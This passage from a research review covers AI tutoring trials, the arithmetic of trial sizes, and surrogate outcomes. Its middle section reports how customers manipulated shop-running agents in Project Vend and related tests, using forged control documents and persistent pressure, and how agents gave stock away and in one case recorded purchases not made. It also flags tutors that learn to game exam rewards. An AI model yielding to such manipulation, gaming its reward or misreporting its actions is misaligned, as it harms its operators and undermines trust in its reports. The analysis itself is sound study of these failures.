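| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 adults in all | Unrelated videos | One hour | 6.2 points (4.1 to 8.2) |
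| | | Human tutors | One hour | −0.6 points (90% interval: −2.2 to 1.0) |
| Oreopoulos and Low | About 2,500 pupils | Usual remedial maths | Two years | 0.04 SD per term (0.00 to 0.08) |
| Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues | Over 6,000 pupils | Same software without AI | One class, test a week later | About 3 points on some practised material, marginally significant |

The Harvard trial compared the tutor with a well-designed class, which is a demanding standard. According to KQED, Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and the other in class, so differences between students largely cancel out. But the test came immediately after the lesson, and students chose how long to spend with the tutor.

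In Nigeria, the pupils with Copilot attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions that the control group didn't have. They worked in pairs, with teachers supplying the opening prompts and keeping them on task. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. The effect also appeared on the school's own exam, at 0.21 SD, which makes it less likely that pupils had only learned to answer the programme's test.

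Only 64% of the pupils assigned to Copilot and 50% of the control group took the programme's final test. If weaker pupils in the Copilot group were especially likely to miss it, the measured effect would be too large. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils. However, leaving out the largest school reduced the effect on the whole test from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

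The World Bank team equates the six-week gain with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* traces this large figure to an estimate that a school year in poorer countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports that 1,763 pupils in 12 schools took part in Google DeepMind's eight-week trial and that maths scores rose by 0.258 SD, or 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That range seems to come from the same conversion. In both countries, the pupils who were already strongest gained most.

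Northcutt and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that current models can tutor as well as people, at least for an hour. The researchers counted a difference of up to 4.1 points as equivalent, and the whole interval lies within that range. They showed equivalence for maths and for the two subjects combined, but not for verbal questions alone. The control group watched unrelated videos instead of practising, so part of the 6-point gain may come from practising questions for an hour rather than from conversation.

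### Adding a tutor to practice software

The pupils in the Khanmigo trial were below grade level in maths and already had daily remedial sessions. Within each school, some grades were randomly assigned to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the others kept their usual mix of teaching and software. Over a full school year, the effect was 0.06 SD, with a 95% interval that just includes zero.

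Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what they would expect from Khan Academy practice without AI. One likely reason is that pupils rarely used the tutor. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well Khanmigo teaches pupils who talk to it.

NUMI tests the AI more cleanly, because pupils with and without it used the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers also varied whether pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, pupils with AI scored about 3 points higher than those without it a week later on the first exercise type they had practised. They did no better on the corresponding question from a topic they hadn't practised.

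During practice, the AI made pupils more likely to answer correctly on their next attempt after a mistake, but its effect on later learning was small and uncertain. A training method that rewards a tutor for the student's next correct reply, like the one Scarlatos and colleagues used with simulated students, would have rewarded the immediate gain. The three-in-a-row rule gives a stronger reason not to treat success in practice as a measure of learning. It raised the share of pupils who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but on its own it produced no clear improvement a week later.

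Other trials found no clear benefit. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* describes a semester-long experiment with about 450 undergraduates, in which an AI tutor had no significant effect on achievement, interest or engagement. If the researchers split the students evenly and did not adjust for earlier scores, an effect would have to be at least 0.26 SD for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial could easily have missed a benefit the size of Khanmigo's.

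In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), all the pupils had an AI literacy tutor, and some were randomly assigned a person to encourage them to use it. Nearly half of those without this encouragement never used the tutor. The encouragement added one to four minutes of use a week but did not raise achievement. Pupils used the tutor too little for the trial to show whether the tutor itself works.

### Tutors with a person in between

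In some trials, a person checked every AI message before students received it. The LearnLM team at Google and the maths platform Eedi ran one such trial over seven weeks with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. LearnLM, a model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted each message, and an expert tutor approved, edited or replaced it (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

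A pupil who got the first question of a topic wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on the pupil's group. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM. The pupil then retried the question and later moved on to the next topic.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | First question of the next topic |
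|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Like many simulated-student rewards, the trial measured whether students got the same problem right after a lesson. Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on this measure, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. LearnLM and human tutors were almost level on the repeated problem, and LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead on the next topic. The 95% interval for that lead runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so it may be due to chance.

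The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. When they changed a draft, it was often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. The results therefore apply to LearnLM and a tutor together, and pupils might have given up more often with LearnLM alone.

The trial is also a reason for caution about simulated scores. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, a simulated student gained far less from a version of LearnLM than from GPT-4o. The version used in the schools was probably similar, since it was also built on a Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The prompts and measures differed, and the schools had human supervisors, so the comparison doesn't directly test the simulator. But a developer who kept only the tutors with the largest simulated gains would have discarded a model that seems to have helped real pupils.

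In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of human tutors an AI tool that suggested replies to pupils. These tutors could press a button to see the suggestions, then use, edit or ignore them. The trial ran for about seven weeks in a US school district, with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6. At the end of each session, pupils could take a short test on the day's topic. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62% when the tutor did not. The 95% interval for the difference was about 1 to 7 percentage points.

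Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors benefited most, with pass rates rising from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the adviser asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise. End-of-year maths scores showed no significant effect, but an effect would have been hard to detect because pupils switched between tutors with and without the adviser, so most had similar exposure to it.

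### No trial of a tutor trained on outcomes

None of these trials appears to have tested a tutor that learned what to say from an outcome reward. Most of the tutors were general models with written instructions, and LearnLM was further trained in how to conduct a teaching conversation. The Hechinger Report describes a related experiment in a five-month Python course, in which students did better on the final exam when an AI system adapted the difficulty of the problems to them. That experiment compared ways of ordering problems, not ways of talking to students.

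It is therefore unclear whether training on simulated students makes a model a better tutor for real ones. The most direct test would randomly assign students to use the model from either before or after this training, with the same instructions and the same amount of time, and then give them an exam without help. Comparing the trained tutor with no tutoring wouldn't show whether the training helped, since the model might have been just as useful before it.

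### How many students a comparison needs

Suppose 60% of students answer an exam question correctly after using the old tutor, and the new tutor would raise this to 65%. The number of students needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.60)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The brackets contain the random variation in the two groups' answers. The result is about 1,470 students per group, or 2,940 to compare just two policies.

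Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of students needed. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62.5% requires almost 6,000 students per group. Trials that assign whole classes instead of individual students need more, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates, detecting a rise from 60% to 65% requires 3.4 times as many students, about 5,000 per group instead of 1,470.

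A longer exam helps a lot, because a single answer is weak evidence of what a student knows. Northcutt and colleagues used 27 questions, and their figures imply that students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With that exam as the outcome, about 170 students per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between two tutors.

Researchers can also reduce the number of students needed by adjusting for anything that predicts exam scores. If a pre-test correlates at 0.7 with the exam, adjusting for it removes about half of the variation in scores and so halves the number needed. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes how to get an additional predictor from a language model. The researchers show the model pairs of participants, ask it to pick one from each pair, and count how often it picks each participant.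 Because tutors are still assigned at random, a poor prediction reduces precision but doesn't bias the comparison toward either tutor.

Even with these savings, trials are too slow to guide each step of training. Tutor CoPilot's designers estimate that a year of access might raise maths scores by 0.024 SD. A trial that didn't adjust for earlier scores would need about 27,000 pupils per group to confirm an effect that small.

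### Whether a trial can supply the reward

Trials come closer than any simulator to measuring whether a tutor helps students learn. Their results are hard to use as a training reward, because training requires a reward for each conversation and a trial gives an average for each policy. One student's exam score is a noisy substitute because it depends heavily on what the student already knew.

A real student can have a first lesson on a topic only once, whereas a simulated student can repeat it, as it does eight times per problem in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method. Developers could compare similar real students, but they would need many more conversations to average out the differences between them. One pass through the method's roughly 2,000 problems already takes about 16,000 conversations, and in a trial with real people, each would need a student and a later exam.

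A tutor trained on exam results could also learn to exploit the exam. If a developer used the same exam to reward thousands of lessons, the tutor could learn which topics came up and drill only those. Northcutt and colleagues were worried enough about this to keep the final test from their AI tutors and forbid them to speculate about its contents, although the trial didn't train the tutors. A developer who did train a tutor this way would need to keep changing the questions and judge the finished tutor on an exam not used in training.

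The length of the trial matters too. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited research on these tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found many evaluations of teaching style, far fewer measurements of what people learned, and especially little on whether learning lasts or carries over to new problems. A reward based on an exam an hour after the lesson would leave that out. But with longer trials, developers may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

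### Using trials to check a cheaper measure

A more practical use of trials is to find out which less expensive measures can be trusted. Researchers who have tested a dozen tutors on real students can have the same tutors teach simulated students, then check whether the tutors with larger simulated gains also produced larger real gains. They can check expert ratings or a language-model judge the same way. If a measure tracks the real gains, developers can use it to screen new tutors and run trials only on the best candidates.

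A check on whether one outcome predicts another has to compare tutors, not individual pupils. Wang and colleagues found that each additional end-of-session test a pupil completed was associated with a 0.02 SD higher score on a later maths test, and they used this link to estimate the effect of a year with Tutor CoPilot. But pupils who complete more tests may just be better at maths, in which case a tutor could raise the number of completed tests without teaching pupils anything. Bastani and colleagues' open chatbot raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, so this kind of inference can get even the direction of a tutor's effect wrong.

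Northcutt and colleagues' trial is closest to what this check needs, because it tested many tutors with the same exam. Human experts also compared the tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and the conversations were scored by fixed rules for features such as asking students to explain. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. The researchers suspect that fast replies helped, because in maths, students who got faster replies sent more messages and solved more practice problems. The experts judged written plans, so they would not have seen how fast the tutors replied.

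Even this trial is too small to validate a measure with confidence. Each AI tutor taught about 165 sessions, so its average gain has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. Suppose the tutors' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. A measure that predicted those true effects perfectly would then have an expected correlation with the trial's results of only

1 / √(1² + 1.3²) ≈ 0.6

With 12 tutors, a useless measure would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. So a perfect measure would often fall short of the usual standard of evidence, and a good but imperfect one would usually do so. Four times as many sessions, about 8,500 in total, would raise the expected correlation for a perfect measure to about 0.84. Including some deliberately poor tutors would also raise it, but only by making the comparison easier.

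Several research groups could pool their trials to get enough tutors, if they recorded the same data. They would need to share each student's assigned tutor, earlier scores and answers to every exam question, preferably including a delayed exam. They would also need to report which students dropped out, since the students who remain with each tutor may no longer be comparable. Where people edited the AI's messages, the research groups would need both the draft and the final version to separate the tutor's contribution from the editor's.

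To test a new simulator against a past trial, researchers also need the tutor itself, including the exact model, its instructions and the lesson materials. Transcripts alone don't show what the tutor would say to a simulated student. Open-weight models are easier to preserve because researchers can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

Northcutt and colleagues have released their code and anonymised data from a platform with over 175,000 messages between students and AI, and De Simone and colleagues have published a package for reproducing their analysis. Children's conversations are harder to share. An agreement with the school district protects the student data from Tutor CoPilot. Removing names also doesn't always make a transcript anonymous, because pupils sometimes mention a phone number or tell a story that identifies them. A school could instead keep the transcripts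 and run other researchers' scoring programs on them, releasing only the averages for each tutor.

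## How people adapt to and game conversational agents

In training, an agent looks for weaknesses in a fixed simulator. After deployment, customers can do the same to the agent, which is now fixed too. A static simulator doesn't reproduce customers' search for weaknesses, even if it imitates first-time customers perfectly.

### What changes when customers come back

Real customers return, remember what worked and tell each other, but a simulated customer usually starts from fixed instructions, with no memory of earlier conversations.

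Suppose a shop's agent wrongly grants one kind of request, losing $50 each time, and newcomers make that request in one conversation out of 200. A simulator that gets this rate right would predict a loss of $250 per 1,000 conversations. Now suppose the first real customer who succeeds tells the others, and half of all later customers make the same request. The expected loss over 1,000 conversations is then about $20,000. The simulator's rate was right for newcomers, but it underestimates the loss because customers make the request far more often once they hear that it works.

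People miss some weaknesses because they search less thoroughly than programs do. Top Diplomacy players, for example, missed the flaws in DORA that a program exploited. Adaptation can also help an agent. A returning customer who remembers that the agent asks for an order number may give it in the first message, as simulated customers do, which narrows the transfer gap.

### Knowing that the partner is a machine

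People may change tactics as soon as they learn what they are talking to. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play this game repeatedly with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which one they faced.

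The bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but only while people believed the bots were human. Participants who knew they faced a bot stayed biased against it, even after experiencing its consistently cooperative behavior.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that help desks run by bots might likewise work faster if the bots could pass as people. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which used the prisoner's dilemma. A player in that game can gain by betraying the partner, but a caller who wants a refund has little to gain by obstructing the help desk.

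The finding applies more directly to negotiation. Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy did not know that one of the players was a program, so its results may overstate how well it would do against people who knew. A developer can tell a prompted simulator that it is talking to a machine, but needs data from people to check whether the simulator then reacts as people would.

### What a hard bargain does to the next one

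Mell observes in *Human-Like Agents for Repeated Negotiation* that people often behave similarly, but not identically, with agents and with other people. Mell and colleagues later studied how one negotiation changes a person's approach to the next. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) had people instruct agents to negotiate for them and found signs that real negotiating experience can change which tactics people endorse.

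Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) followed this up with three studies in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. The first related people's approval of deceptive tactics to their earlier negotiating experience and to whether they acted through a representative. The second looked at how negative that experience had been. In the third, the researchers used agents designed to give people a particular kind of bad negotiation, and this predictably changed how much people endorsed deception.

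According to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), as little as ten minutes of bad experience could affect whether people intend to use more deception in future negotiations. The tactics in this research included lying, withholding information and feigning anger.

This matters for an agent that meets the same people again. Suppose a firm seller earns $70 in a first negotiation and a fair seller earns $60. People who have met the firm seller start to mislead it, so it earns only $55 in each later negotiation, while the fair seller keeps earning $60. After three negotiations both have earned $180, and the fair seller is ahead from then on. In a simulator without memory, the firm seller would earn $70 every time.

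The studies don't show how large such losses are, because they measured what people approved of or intended to do. People who endorse lying in a questionnaire may still bargain honestly, particularly with someone they expect to meet again.

Repeated encounters can also leave both sides better off. *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* describes a conversational agent that uses "favors and ledgers", a strategy in which one side gives way now and the other returns the favour later. Some deals are possible only across several negotiations, and an agent can't learn to make them from a simulator that keeps no record of earlier favours.

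### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each company.

A formula determines how much the customers buy, and they never say anything. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to seven cans. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

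Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then set up a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

| | *Vending-Bench* | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
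| Customers | A sales formula | Almost all Anthropic employees |
| Customers can ask for a discount | No | Yes |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o, writing as real wholesalers | Andon Labs, acting as the wholesaler |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in net worth | The shop lost money |

The average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from five runs, and the worst ended at $476. One person who tried the simulation for five hours reached $844.

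The real shop's first phase lasted about a month. Customers talked the agent into giving them many discount codes, and some used these to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also priced metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss.

Anthropic employees also pointed out the agent's mistakes, but the corrections didn't last. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was an employee. The agent agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days. The agent did not reliably retain the reasons for refusing discounts, so customers who remembered that asking had worked could ask again.

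The drop from profit in *Vending-Bench* to loss in the office does not measure a transfer gap, because the models were different and nobody trained an agent in the simulation and then moved it to the office. But the office did show how an agent responds when people ask for favours, which *Vending-Bench* could not have measured. The simulation uses a formula to turn prices into sales, so no customers ask for favours, and an agent that gives in to every request would lose nothing by it.

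Some of the losses had nothing to do with customers gaming the agent. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks available online for $15, and kept charging $3 for a drink that employees could take free from a nearby fridge. A human manager with ordinary business sense would have avoided both mistakes.

### More machines and a harder simulation

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines run by agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes people at most sites trying several times a day to trick the agents or make them misbehave. In one case, an agent agreed to sell a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000.

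Many of these customers worked in AI and were testing the agents for fun, which Andon Labs concedes makes the setting less realistic. Ordinary shoppers would probably try fewer tricks, but people who could make real money might be more persistent than the office testers, most of whom had little to gain.

Andon Labs used what it had learned from the machines to make its simulation harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. Suppliers may overcharge the agent or change the terms of a deal, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers can demand costly refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

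A supplier that is dishonest from the start is a better test than one that is always honest, but it differs from a supplier that becomes dishonest after learning what an agent will accept. A companion test, Vending-Bench Arena, has several agents run competing machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. These competitors do respond to the agent, but they are programs rather than people.

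Developers have since built similar tests for other businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores and a supermarket, and points out that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after a sale. Simulating a full year captures those delayed effects, but a longer simulation doesn't by itself make the simulated customers learn.

### Later phases of the real shop

The second phase of Project Vend went better. The team moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They gave the agent better tools, including records of customers and item costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The shop opened in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

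The team also added a second agent as chief executive. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. A developer who counted only discounts would have overestimated the improvement, because the shop was also giving money away in other forms.

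Customers' behavior had changed as well. Anthropic reports that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had "moved on to other tricks". They proposed contracts the agent should have refused, made false claims about what colleagues had decided and tried to buy gold below its market price. The improvement in profits therefore reflects both a better agent and different customer behavior, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

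After many months, the attempts at Anthropic slowed down, so the company looked for new testers and lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, describes the test in an article carried by To Vima.

The first version of the agent followed its rules when only a handful of colleagues were in the chat, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them persisted for more than 140 messages, while the simulated tutoring lessons described earlier end at 16 turns. Within days, the agent had given away almost all its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

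Part of the reason may be the number of people. If each user has an independent 2% chance of finding an approach that works, at least one of five users will succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 70 about 76% of the time. Here one success was enough for everyone, because the agent set all its prices to zero. Another explanation, from Anthropic and Andon Labs, is that the accumulated messages may have filled the model's input and made it lose track of its instructions. Separate simulated conversations would not reveal that problem either.

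After a week, the newsroom switched to the second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. This version refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Then a journalist who had defeated the first version returned with forged documents about who controlled the business. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

By June 2026, a similar trick had failed on a newer agent. About 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* asked it to obtain supplies for a conference and tried to mislead it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agent rejected a forged letter and refused requests for prohibited goods. It also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. The agent seems to have resisted deception better than the older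 newsroom agent, but fewer people tested it and they had less time to learn its habits.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the office machine now runs so well that people could hardly do much better. In the simulation, the best model earns only about a quarter of what the company thinks a strong human strategy could, so simulated sellers don't always look better than real ones. The two statements needn't conflict, because an office machine may offer fewer chances to make money than the simulated one.

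Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a larger experiment, Andon Market, a shop open to the public and managed by an agent called Luna. Its funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers and little worth buying, which suggests that the shop has more trouble attracting customers than resisting them.

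### Whether retraining catches up

Developers can respond by retraining the agent on the conversations in which people beat it, since these contain the situations that the simulator left out. If hundreds of customers use the same trick, a single fix stops them all. Anthropic has suggested a related approach, using reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions and discourage sales at a loss.

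Project Vend has not tested this reply, because the team never trained a model specifically to run the shop. It changed the instructions and tools in both phases, and also changed the model in the second. The results show that improving the agent can fix old weaknesses and that people then look for others, but they don't show how quickly retraining on customers' conversations would work.

Whether it keeps up depends on two speeds. Suppose that after each fix people need G days to find a new trick, and developers then need D days to notice it, retrain the agent and release the new version. In the long run, the share of days on which customers have a working trick is

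D / (D + G)

If customers need 5 days to find a trick and developers need 10 to fix it, customers have a working trick two thirds of the time. If each fix makes the next weakness harder to find, so that customers need 50 days, the share falls to 17%. The share is the same if customers still need 5 days but developers fix each trick in one. How much a trick costs while it works also matters, and the newsroom's agent gave away nearly everything within days.

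The behaviour of users and the agent can stabilise even if the agent still has weaknesses, because people stop looking for them when another attempt is unlikely to be worth the effort. Few people would spend an afternoon arguing for a free bag of crisps, but more would do so for a $50,000 credit. Behaviour is less likely to stabilise when people share the weaknesses they find, because everyone can benefit from one person's work. New customers may also keep searching because they enjoy it, even after earlier ones have lost interest.

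Retraining can also create a new weakness. An agent trained on hundreds of dishonest refund claims may start to refuse honest ones, and a developer who corrects this may end up switching back and forth between strict and lenient agents, like the shop described earlier. The developer would need to track honest customers' outcomes as well as the losses from tricks, because otherwise each stricter agent would look like an improvement.

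Limits outside the conversation remove some of the need to keep up with customers' new arguments. If the checkout software blocks any sale below cost, no argument will get a customer that sale, even one the developers haven't seen before. But the shop can then no longer clear old stock at a loss, and the rule leaves open other routes, such as refunds, which need their own limits. Anthropic counted making the agent follow procedures among its most effective changes, while its second agent, built on the same model, shared many of the first one's blind spots.

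### Following the same people over time

The most direct evidence on adaptation would come from having the same people talk to a simulator-trained agent repeatedly. Lewis, He, Liao, Shi, Suh and Wu and their colleagues all tested such agents with people, but their main results are averages over conversations, which can't show whether someone's tenth conversation went differently from their first.

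Some of the data for this may already exist. Liao and colleagues' crowd workers averaged almost 20 conversations each with versions of the model. Comparing each worker's early and late games could show whether people learned the model's habits, if the analysis accounted for which version each game used. It would reveal little about tricks people pass on to each other if the workers had no contact.

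A new experiment could keep one trained agent unchanged for several weeks and randomly assign people to meet it either every week or only in the last week. If the agent did worse with returning participants than with new ones in the last week, their experience with it would be the likely reason, since both groups would meet the same agent at the same time. A third group, whose members could talk to each other between sessions, would show how much sharing their experience adds to the effect. Repeating the experiment with the untrained version of the agent would show whether training on a static simulator had made it easier to exploit.

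## Short-term outcomes and later effects on people

A conversation can end well and still leave someone worse off a month later. Developers can rarely wait that long before they reward or release an agent, so they rely on surrogate outcomes, such as a solved practice problem or a promise to pay. Medical researchers have the same difficulty, and in cancer studies they often use tumour size as a surrogate for mortality.

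### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose 90% of students who solve a practice problem later pass a test, compared with 50% of those who don't solve it. With the current tutor, 70% of students solve the problem, so the share who pass is

0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% = 78%

A new tutor raises the share who solve the problem to 80%. If solvers and non-solvers pass as often as before, 82% of students will pass. But suppose the new tutor's help replaces some of the students' own thinking, and only 80% of solvers now pass. The result is then

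0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 74%

Students using the new tutor do 10 points better on the practice problem but 4 points worse on the test. The open chatbot in the Turkish trial similarly raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate (here, the practice result), and people with a better surrogate tend to do better later, yet the treatment makes the later result worse. Checking the correlation again wouldn't reveal the problem, because students who solve the practice problem with the new tutor still pass the test more often than those who don't, 80% against 50%.

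The prediction can also fail without any harm to the students. If solving the problem teaches nothing and only shows which students were already good at maths, the extra 10 students in every 100 who solve it still have only a 50% chance of passing, and the overall pass rate doesn't change.

| Tutor | Solve the problem | Solvers who pass | All students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 90% | 78% |
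| New, if solving helps as much as it seemed to | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| New, if solving is only a sign of ability | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| New, if its help replaces thought | 80% | 80% | 74% |

In 1989 Prentice proposed what *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls the first operational criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know someone's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had must tell us nothing more about the later result. In the example,

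P(pass | practice result, new tutor) = P(pass | practice result, current tutor)

Of the three possible results for the new tutor, only the overall pass rate of 82% meets this criterion, because in that case 90% of solvers and 50% of non-solvers pass with either tutor. A developer can't confirm the criterion from practice results alone, because it depends on test results under the new tutor.

Weaker conditions are enough to rule out a reversal, and *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three. For the tutors, these are that solvers pass at least as often as non-solvers, that the new tutor doesn't reduce solving, and that among students with the same practice result, those with the new tutor pass at least as often as the rest. The first two hold throughout the example. The third fails when students use the tutor's help instead of thinking, and as before, this is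 the condition that needs later data to check.

### Predicting the later result from several early ones

Using more early measurements can help predict a later result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes how to combine several into one prediction. Researchers first fit a model that predicts later results from early ones, using records of people for whom both are known. They then run a short experiment, use the model to predict each participant's later result, and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

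Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of follow-up. They found that they could have estimated the programme's long-term effect on average employment from employment in the first six quarters. This would have reduced the standard errors, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35%.

In the tutoring example, the developers could add a second problem that students solve alone. Suppose that among students who solved the first problem, 95% of those who also solve the second pass the test, and 55% of those who don't. With the current tutor, seven in eight students who solve the first problem also solve the second, which gives the original 90% pass rate for this group. If only five in eight do so with the new tutor, the group's predicted pass rate falls to 80%, and the index correctly predicts an overall pass rate of 74%.

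*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the method needs. First, the short experiment must be a fair comparison, which random assignment provides. Second, the early results, together with what researchers know about people beforehand, must capture the treatment's entire effect on the later result. Third, early results must predict later ones in the experiment the same way they did in the old records. The third assumption is doubtful for a new kind of agent, since the records come from conversations that did not involve that agent.

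Hidden differences between people can also bias estimates of long-term effects. People with more free time may use a service more both this week and next year, so records exaggerate how much an extra hour this week would increase use next year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, where estimates of long-term effects from ordinary records were often biased and some had the wrong sign.

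Even so, early and late results usually point the same way on online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues report that 26 workshop experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that early results rarely reverse. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) suggests that running more short tests is worth the loss of reliability.

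Sometimes, though, short-term and long-term effects go in opposite directions. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, the biggest effect came from no longer demoting clickbait and pages built to carry advertising. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Such reversals are most common when a change makes something more enticing but less useful, and training an agent on immediate approval pushes it in that direction. The platforms' short-term results also come from tracking real people for days or weeks, whereas a simulated conversation is measured only up to its last turn.

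The choice of surrogate matters more when a program optimises it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which took 18 months of revenue as the real goal, found that a policy optimised for a surrogate index detectably beat the status quo, while one optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not.

### Money won and feelings afterwards

The reward for negotiating agents usually depends on the price, but people also come away with feelings about the deal. In *What do People Value when they Negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu call these feelings subjective value and divide them into feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship. They developed a questionnaire to measure all four, so researchers can compare feelings with money as predictors of what happens after the negotiation.

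In *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (2009), Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff followed people who had negotiated job offers. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job a year later, and were less inclined to leave. The economic value of the deal had no apparent effect on any of these.

This was a survey, so part of the link may come from temperament, since a cheerful person may rate both the negotiation and the job highly. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, ran a later experiment with a more objective outcome, performance in a second negotiation. Negotiators who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after adjusting for their first-round economic results. They were also more eager to negotiate with the same person again, whereas first-round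 economic results were not associated with that eagerness.

The effects of bad treatment also seem to last. Vanderbilt University's *On the Wrong Foot* describes a survey in which MBAs who felt unfairly treated in job negotiations were more inclined to leave six months later, though only 31 answered the follow-up. But good feelings don't always lead to better outcomes later. Becker and Curhan (2018) report a counterexample involving pride and anger in *The Dark Side of Subjective Value in Sequential Negotiations*.

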